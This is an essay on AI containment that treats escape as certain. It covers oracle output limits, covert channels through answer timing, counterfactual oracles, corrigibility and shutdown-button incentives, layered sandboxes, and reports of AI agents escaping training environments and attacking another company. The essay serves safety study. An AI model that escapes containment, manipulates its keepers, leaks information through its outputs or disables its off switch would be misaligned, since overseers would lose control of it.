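- Catastrophe (AND)
  - The AI escapes (OR)
    - through people
    - through the machine
  - The AI would cause a catastrophe if it got out

Suppose a laboratory thinks its AI has a 10% chance of escaping and a 5% chance of having aims that would lead to catastrophe if it escaped. If these are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. The designers then assume escape is certain and work out what they would have to do to bring the chance of catastrophe back to 0.5%.

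| What the designers suppose | Chance of escape | Chance of catastrophic aims | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their best estimates | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Escape is certain | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Escape is certain, but they have made the AI's aims safer | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| They have made its aims safer, and the box works as estimated | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

To meet their safety target without relying on the box, the designers have to make catastrophic aims ten times less likely. If they succeed, the box is extra protection and probably lowers the real risk to 0.05%.

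If designers treat escape as certain, the causes of escape no longer affect the result of their analysis. They also don't have to answer the difficult questions of whether a persuader could talk its way out, whether it could hack its way out, and how closely the two abilities go together.

Assuming escape also protects the designers against a mistake in the first row. Multiplying 10% by 5% is correct only if the AI's aims have nothing to do with whether it escapes, and they probably do, since an AI with dangerous aims has more reason to try. If every AI with such aims would escape, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. It can't be higher, because a catastrophe in this tree requires dangerous aims, so assuming escape gives the designers an upper limit that holds however aims and escape are related.

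### What developers give up

Making an AI's aims ten times safer is hard. Barrett and Baum say there is no clear consensus on what it takes to make a superintelligence's goals safe. A laboratory that takes seriously the conservative assumption that an AI could escape may have to wait until someone works out how to do this, and do without whatever the AI could have done in the meantime.

How long a developer waits to launch an AI depends partly on what evidence of safety it would accept. Some researchers want mathematical proofs before anyone switches the AI on, for example that its goals won't change as it improves itself. Others would shape the goals while the AI learns, somewhat as parents bring up a child. Barrett and Baum note that the second approach could allow an earlier launch, which might matter if several laboratories were racing each other. Supporters of proof reply that shaping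 goals this way could give designers false confidence about how the AI will behave outside its training.

Delay can be dangerous because a less careful competitor may finish first. Barrett and Baum also cite a suggestion that an AI built earlier would have worse hardware and programming tools, so it would improve itself more slowly and give people more time to step in.

These dangers should be counted against the precaution. The $50 million study in the earlier example removes 40% of a 5% risk, a reduction of two percentage points. If the delay raised the chance of an equally bad accident at a competitor by three points, the study would do more harm than good, even ignoring its price. Laboratories therefore have a reason to agree on precautions, but a single laboratory can't assume that the most cautious course is the safest.

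### Objections to designing for the worst case

#### Unlimited losses would justify any cost

If an escape could kill everyone, and the loss *L* includes all the people who would otherwise have lived in the future, *L* becomes so large that almost any precaution passes the decision rule. A laboratory would have to spend everything it had to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of escape. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon demands your wallet and threatens a harm so large that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems to be a reason to pay.

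Price replies that people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to ignore the subject. It is less helpful to an engineer deciding whether to buy a fifth lock, because the chance that this particular lock prevents a disaster may be tiny.

Ord and colleagues discuss whether their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't cause a disaster. They answer that when there is no plausible way for an action to destroy the world, not acting seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. An AI escaping from a box is different, because people can describe in detail how it would happen, and some AIs have already left their sandboxes.

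They also show that the rule can work with a finite loss. In their collider example, they count only the 6.5 billion people then alive and suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. The extra risk from a possible flaw in the safety argument must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be under 0.15%. These limits are demanding, but a physicist could at least argue about whether the collider meets them.

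A laboratory can also avoid much of the problem by comparing precautions with each other. All the precautions against one escape share the same *p* and *L*, so the best use of a fixed budget depends only on how much each would reduce the loss relative to its cost. The fifth lock will usually rank low. If the laboratory counts future lives in *L*, it must also count them in *c*, because a delayed AI might have prevented some other catastrophe.

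#### An omnipotent adversary would defeat every design

In Yudkowsky's test, designers have to build an AI that wouldn't use its power against them even if it could do anything. No lock could hold such an AI, but designers can still plan for one because they don't have to defeat it, and more power doesn't by itself make an AI more hostile. Yudkowsky concedes that there may be no design that could use unlimited power well, so he also accepts one that detects the increase in power and shuts itself down.

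The test is still extremely strict. Hardly anyone would trust a colleague with unlimited power, yet most people work together safely, partly because none of them has it. An AI might be safe at every level of ability it will ever reach and still fail the test. Nobody can run the test either, because nobody can make an AI omnipotent. Designers can only reason about what an omnipotent AI would do, and their reasoning may contain mistakes.

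The conservative assumption avoids most of this because it grants the AI one specific power, the ability to escape, just as cryptographers assume an attacker knows the cipher. Designers can also put an AI in a simulation where it seems to have escaped and watch what it does, though an AI that recognised the simulation might behave better than it would outside.

#### Exaggerated threats draw effort away from real ones

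The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor shows how worst-case design can go wrong. A valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The investigating commission found that regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, assuming that a plant that could cope with those could cope with anything smaller. The containment building, the second line of defence, did hold.

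A laboratory that thinks only about a superintelligence persuading someone to release it could neglect a badly configured network. That would have been a serious mistake in 2026, when Anthropic's models reached the internet because someone had left them connected to it.

Critics make a broader version of this complaint about AI. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He thinks people should care about both present and future risks, and points out that decisions made now may limit what anyone can do later. But he accepts that time and money are finite, and exaggerating one risk diverts them from others.

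Suppose a laboratory can spend $10 million on one of two safeguards. The first would halve a $10 billion loss from an escape that has a 0.1% chance of being possible, for an expected saving of $5 million. The second would halve a $1 billion loss from theft of the model, which has a 5% chance of happening, for an expected saving of $25 million. If the laboratory set the chance that escape is possible at 100% when making its decision, it would value the first safeguard at $5 billion and choose it. It would then spend $10 million for an expected saving of $5 million, and the model would be easier to steal than if it had chosen the second.

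So designers should assume escape when they check whether a design is safe, but use their honest estimate of *p* when they divide a budget. They use the estimate to decide whether it is worth building an AI that would be safe outside its box. If it is, they test the design by supposing that the AI has already got out.

A designer could also take the assumption too literally and leave out containment. Barrett and Baum mention that some developers might do this because they think containment wouldn't work. But the possibility of escape is no reason to make it easier, and the last row of the table shows how much containment can still help when it works.

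### A judgement of low risk that relied on limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe. One danger it covered was misalignment, in which a model has aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic judged this risk to be low as of July. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

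Three METR researchers reviewed the judgement in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

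The review was fairly light. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Examples found only in the internal version made the researchers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also began with ability, claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected all its behaviour. If a model did, though, Anthropic said only that its safeguards, the second line of defence in Yudkowsky's terms, were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

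The METR researchers reasonably counted limited ability as evidence, because they were estimating the risk from particular models at a particular time, and a model that can't do something won't do it. But a developer can't rely on limited ability when designing the next model. Yudkowsky's complaint about relying too heavily on guesses applies here, because developers have to guess what each new model can do, and the answer is becoming harder to find.

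METR (2026) had already run into this difficulty in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on past trends and information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

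Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that anyone can do much better now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AIs that improve other AIs might suddenly become far more capable. She also thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove.

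Limited ability had not kept the models in their sandboxes, either. OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July, the month Anthropic's judgement covers, and Anthropic's own models had by then broken into real organisations. Their limited ability did restrict the damage. In the decision rule, *p* was already high for some environments, and the risk was low because *L* was small. If a model has an even chance of escaping and a $50 million precaution would prevent 40% of the loss, the precaution is worth its cost once the expected loss from an escape passes $250 million. A more capable model could do enough damage to pass that point even if it were no better at escaping.

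## How the assumption changes the design of safe AI

Designers who assume that a persuasive AI can escape account for this to different degrees in their proposals. A strong box with careful guards still depends on keeping the AI inside. Limiting an oracle to a few answers guards against the possibility that it could manipulate anyone it talked to. In the most demanding proposals, designers assume that the AI will get out, so they try to make it harmless even then.

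### Strong walls and shared keys

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the longer paper *Thinking Inside the Box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes an extreme form of physical isolation. The AI sits in a Faraday cage that contains inert gas or a vacuum, and it controls few or no moving parts. The cage is surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper can set off, all inside a concrete bunker. The paper recommends "dumb" precautions over clever ones, because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't break through a wall without limbs.

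Technical barriers can only prevent escape by technical means, and even then they leave gaps. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the service OpenAI's agents broke through this year was their only permitted route to the network. The agents began looking for a way out around April and had found one by late May.

Fully disconnecting the computer is harder than it sounds. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warn that developers may add connections themselves to get around a technical inconvenience. They add that disconnection does not protect the tests, because a disconnected AI could still alter the log files researchers use to judge it, or tamper with the hardware so that part of it survives into the next experiment.

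A laboratory can guard against an AI persuading staff to release it by requiring several of them to agree first. In the earlier example, requiring all five staff members to agree cut the AI's chance of release to about 3%. For shutdown, any one of the five should be able to switch the AI off. The AI would then have to talk all five out of doing so, which again gives it about a 3% chance of staying on.

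Letting any one of several people stop the AI causes delays and false alarms. If five people have this power, and each independently has a 1% chance of using it needlessly in any month, the laboratory has about a 45% chance of at least one needless stop in a year.

Shared authority also protects only the decision the laboratory calls "release". Five people who would never agree to release the AI might all approve a medicine it designed, and the design could contain something none of them understood. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes another way control could fail, in which the AI becomes so important to the economy that nobody dares turn it off. Even while contained, it would then have much of the power its keepers hoped to deny it.

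### Oracles with few possible answers

If people can't be trusted to resist what the AI tells them, a designer can restrict what it says. In the experiment with debaters, the AI kept most of its persuasive effect when limited to about 55 words per message. Armstrong and his co-authors consider a stricter limit, an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which leaves no room for an argument.

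The restriction weakens as the answers accumulate. One answer has three possibilities, two answers have 3 × 3 = 9, and twenty answers have

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

or about 3.5 billion possible sequences. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, and 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion, so twenty answers carry almost 32 bits. That is enough to spell out a word of six letters.

Small changes to the rules make a large difference:

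| What the oracle controls | Possibilities per answer | Bits per answer | Bits in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 | 32 |
| The same three answers, sent at any second within a minute | 180 | 7.5 | 150 |
| A probability to three decimal places | About 1,000 | 10 | 200 |

The oracle in the third row gives the same answers as the one in the second, but it can send nearly five times as much information by choosing when to give them. The laboratory can prevent this by holding every answer until a fixed time. Letting an oracle answer with probabilities makes each answer riskier, though one probability can replace several follow-up questions.

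Limiting the number of bits the oracle can output does not limit how much its answers matter. Suppose a laboratory asks whether its next, more powerful AI is safe to switch on. The oracle can mislead the laboratory with a single false "yes". The laboratory might instead use twenty answers to narrow 3.5 billion possible designs down to one, in which case the oracle would have chosen the design. The oracle doesn't have to persuade anyone of anything unusual, because people consulted it in order to follow its advice.

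*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests catching a lying oracle by asking only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, then checking a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers, chosen after the oracle has given them. This would give a good estimate of how often the oracle lies. But if it told one important lie in a million answers, a sample of a thousand would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it.

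Another safeguard is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one. This check is weakest when the answers are shortest, because there are fewer possible lies. Two oracles that lie at random will agree half the time if there are three possible answers, since only two are false, but only about one time in a thousand if there are a thousand possible answers.

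The case for building an oracle anyway is that a safe one should be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts in the world. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an acting AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. That seems right, but agreeing on the goal doesn't tell anyone how to give it to an AI, and an oracle with a different, hidden goal can use even a few answers to achieve it.

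### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke tried to remove the motive for manipulation as well as the opportunity. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Suppose an investor asks the oracle what a company's share price will be in a month. The oracle writes down a prediction, and a random device decides whether to hide it. If the device hides it, nobody ever sees it, and a month later a machine compares it with the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the device doesn't hide it, the investor reads it and the oracle gets no reward.

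Let *p* be the chance that the device hides the answer. The oracle's expected reward is

*p* × (expected accuracy if nobody reads the answer) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The oracle can't change *p*, so it does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

Some predictions make themselves true. Suppose a company's shares would cost around £100 if an oracle made no public prediction, but a public prediction of £40 would cause a panic that brought the price down to exactly £40. An oracle rewarded for ordinary accuracy would predict £40, since that would certainly be right. A counterfactual oracle would predict £100, because causing the panic would not increase its reward. For the same reason, it would get no extra reward for an answer that persuades its reader to release it.

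The answers can also be much longer than one word. A laboratory could ask the oracle to predict the report that its own researchers will finish in a year if they never see the prediction, and might then get a year's research immediately. But the oracle is useful only for questions that someone or something will eventually settle without its help. It can't earn a reward for describing a cure that nobody would otherwise have found, because when its answer is hidden, there would be nothing to compare the answer with.

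Hiding answers is also wasteful, because the oracle gets a reward to learn from only when the device hides its answer. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns slowly. Hiding half of them would speed up learning, but the laboratory would lose half its answers.

The design addresses escape through people but does little to prevent escape through the machine. An oracle that could hack its way out might rig the random device, or trade shares itself until the price matched its hidden prediction, so it still needs a strong box. The oracle also has to care about the reward its designers intended, and training an AI with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will want that reward and nothing else.

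### An oracle that outputs only proofs

Proofs are one kind of answer that people can use without trusting the AI. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at a design based on proofs through a dialogue between Alice, who thinks question-answering AIs sound safe, and Bob, who keeps finding ways they could go wrong.

Alice begins with an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. Bob suggests that the AI could manipulate the radio waves. She puts it inside three layers of simulation, and he replies that it could manipulate the people who read its answers. She limits the answers to a few bits, released at a fixed time, and proposes asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob objects that an AI with bad aims could choose the policy that helped some future hostile AI.

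In Alice's final version, people choose a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the basic assumptions behind nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A checking program reads the proof, prints 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then burned with thermite, and nobody ever sees the proof. Bob concedes that this design might work but says it is now useless.

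If the program has no bugs, the AI can't make it print 1 for an invalid proof. But the AI can make the program print 0 by declining to prove something it could have proved, and a reader of the dialogue pointed out that such an AI could cause trouble. If people asked about twenty statements the AI could prove, it could choose which ones to leave unproved in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways, giving it 20 bits of control over the output.

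Alice defends the design by saying that people could ask the oracle about the Riemann hypothesis, and that it might advance mathematics by more than two centuries of human work. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that most of the effort at MIRI goes into deciding what to prove, so Alice's oracle would put his field perhaps a month ahead. The AI would be more useful if she let it suggest theorems, but it could then influence how people designed the next AI.

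They disagree largely because they want different things from it. Bob wants an AI powerful enough to protect everyone from less careful developers, and the proof oracle isn't one. Alice would be satisfied with something that does a lot of good at little risk. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped produce in November 2026, supports both views. It was a great advance in mathematics, but it is hard to see how it makes anyone safer from AI.

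Bob's verdict looks too harsh for software. As with Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, an engineer could learn something valuable from a single bit confirming that a program has a certain property, and could even use it to strengthen the next box. But she would have to write the specification herself, which is the hard part, so Bob would be right that the oracle leaves much of the work to people.

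#### Chalmers's dilemma

David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that designs like these keep running into the same difficulty because a leakproof system is either impossible or pointless. He imagined confining an AI to a simulated world from which no information could leak out. If people can observe the AI, information about it reaches them and may affect what they do, so the system isn't leakproof. They could prevent this by never observing the AI, but then they might as well not have built it.

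Christiano's cryptographic box doesn't avoid the dilemma, because someone eventually decrypts an answer. But the dilemma applies only to perfect containment. The proof oracle lets out less information than the three-answer oracle, which lets out less than a chatbot, and each is useful for something. Chalmers gives no reason to think that the safest of these is worthless or that the most useful is too dangerous.

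The dilemma suggests that output limits will never be enough for an AI that people want to use widely. Someone who wants an AI to run experiments or advise a government has to let it send complicated messages to many people. If the AI is a superhuman persuader, the designer has to make sure its goals don't lead it to misuse that skill.

### Changing what the AI wants

Corrigibility is the most direct attempt to prevent escape by both persuasion and hacking. A corrigible AI wouldn't talk its keepers out of using the off switch or hack the switch to disable it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, hope that such an AI would also help its creators find and fix its bugs, rather than merely tolerate correction.

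It is hard to specify an AI that lets people shut it down. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues studied the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), using an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose the AI assigns a value of 100 to finishing its task and 0 to being off, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button. Its expected value is 90 if it leaves the button working and 100 if it disables it, so it would accept any loss of value below 10 to disable the button.

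Making shutdown more attractive creates the opposite problem. If the AI assigned 150 to being off, it would want someone to press the button, and a skilled persuader could frighten its keepers into doing so. The designers could instead adjust the values so that the AI expects exactly 100 whether or not the button is pressed. It would then have no reason to interfere with the button or to keep it working. If the button's wire broke, the AI wouldn't give up even one unit of value to report it. It might also write helper programs that ignored the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that corrigibility was still an open problem.

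#### Acting only with approval

A designer could also have the AI plan only with kinds of action that people have approved, and ask about any others. Copying itself to another server or pressing an employee for a password wouldn't be on the list.

Requiring human approval for each action would make AI systems much slower. OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If each agent needed approval for one action a minute, and each approval took ten seconds, about 1,700 people would have to work without a break. The designers would have to approve broad categories of action in advance, and an AI might find a harmful plan made entirely of permitted steps.

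The person who approves an AI's plans is also a gatekeeper. She may not understand what she is allowing, like the gatekeeper who agreed to the "input-only" connection. An AI that needs approval for its plans has a reason to describe them persuasively.

Paul Christiano proposed a variation called approval-directed agents. The AI estimates how highly a person would rate each action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. In principle, tricking her wouldn't help, because she would see through the trick on reflection. This works only if the AI predicts her considered judgement well and gives it more weight than her immediate approval.

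#### Pausing when it learns too much

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should pause when it gains an ability nobody has approved. This would help if designers had underestimated the AI, because it would pause before using the new ability on its keepers or its containment.

However, someone has to define the abilities, and persuasion has no obvious threshold, since an AI might become only a little more convincing each week. It could also gain an ability without changing itself, by recruiting a person or another AI that already had it. METR found this year that its hardest software tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on one model's skill, so the AI's own test might also miss a dangerous ability. An AI trying to finish its task also has a reason to avoid the pause, so pausing depends on something like corrigibility.

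#### Teaching good motives and checking for them

All of these proposals require designers to give an AI a particular motive and then confirm that it has it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that rewarding an AI for safe behavior is much easier than writing out exactly what it should value, but that the values it learns this way are harder to check than explicit ones. Writing rules by hand is also difficult, because even "stay in the box" requires the AI to understand space, time and its own location in the same way that its designers do.

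Developers have mostly chosen to rely on motives, which are easy to teach but hard to check. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, states the motives it wants them to have. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code runs to 37 pages and aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

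THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes two rules that amount to corrigibility. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company because they couldn't complete their tasks in the intended way. A model that followed Microsoft's second rule would have stopped. Microsoft intends a revised version of the code to guide its models from 2027, but it had not used the draft in training, so there is no evidence yet about whether its models will comply.

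### The case for imperfect containment

Even if containment might fail, a laboratory needs some way to study an AI until it knows how to guarantee good motives. Babcock and colleagues defend imperfect containment for this purpose in their 2017 paper, though they agree it isn't a long-term solution. An AI that had learned human values and was corrigible wouldn't need a box, but developers are very unlikely to get both right at the first attempt. A box lets them test and correct what they have built.

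Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a test of whether it is safe to test an AI may itself be unsafe. Their example is an AI whose goal is to get the highest possible score in the game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, so the AI might do this to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits. If it then found that the program recording its score could hold a larger number, it might look for a bug in that program too. After two such successes, it would be running code on a real server and would have learned that exploiting bugs can raise its score.

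They also predicted that an AI under test would probably want to pass, to take control of the test environment and to find security flaws that would help. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents behaved much as predicted. One requirement they set for a container was that experiments running at the same time must not be able to communicate, and the agents' message board broke that rule.

Babcock and colleagues sort containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as using an extra piece of software. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or its developers, and heavy containment, such as allowing only multiple-choice answers, severely reduces what the AI can do. Earlier researchers concentrated on heavy containment, which might offer theoretical guarantees but which a competitive company would probably refuse to use. If every laboratory used a weaker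 form, it could prevent more harm than a nearly perfect one that is never adopted.

A container's convenience affects its safety. If it doesn't work with researchers' usual tools, or takes too long to set up, someone will eventually disable part of it to get on with their work. A person can let the AI out this way even if the AI hasn't persuaded them to.

No single barrier would be strong enough. Babcock and colleagues looked up the main products for isolating programs and found that every one had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. They recommend layering several different kinds of barrier, so that an AI that gets through one meets another it has not yet been able to probe. People would also restrict what they let the AI say as it became more capable. Past some level of intelligence, they should not hold two-way conversations with an AI they don't trust, and past a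 higher level, they should be careful even about reading its log files.

The argument for layered containment is sound for an AI whose abilities are near those of the people guarding it, because such an AI may take long enough to get past each barrier for someone to notice. The argument is much weaker for a superintelligence, which might get through every layer before anyone reacted. Babcock and colleagues themselves saw no reason to think that existing products could withstand an intelligence greater than ours.

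### OpenAI's containment rules

OpenAI now applies much of this approach to its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. This is a form of shared release authority, although "release" here means a product launch.

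During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation. According to 日本時事新聞, the company reasons that, with current methods, developers can't count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Models train without internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits the files and tools a model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and controls at the edge of the network cut off the whole cluster of machines.

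OpenAI also plans for any single safeguard to fail. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that breaking into a single task or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. After a model got out through a misconfigured address-lookup service in September, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

OpenAI has its strongest models attack its containment barriers to find weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, these test agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI can fix the weaknesses it finds, but it concedes that it can't guarantee the barriers will hold against more capable models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护*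 (2026).

If a model does get through, OpenAI can cut off its output within 35 seconds of deciding to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, which also stops models if the system breaks down. It works even if a researcher's own program has no working off switch. But the decision to stop a model may take longer. In September, a person began looking into the escape within about 20 minutes, yet OpenAI took around two and a half hours to stop the run.

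These precautions are expensive and slow research. OpenAI said in August that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that its largest planned training run of one kind was on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. It called full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, an "aspirational north star".

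OpenAI's rules allow for any one barrier failing, but the conservative assumption is that the AI gets past all of them. If that happened during research, the only remaining safeguards would be the model's own motives, which OpenAI says it can't yet rely on, and any limits on its abilities. The barriers are also almost all defences against escape by technical means, rather than by persuading people.

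Persuasion matters more once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their everyday work, before the public can. The model then has access to the internet, the company's source code and Slack, where employees message each other. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on alignment from that point. A persuader with this access wouldn't need anyone to let it out, and could seek help from far more people than a single gatekeeper.
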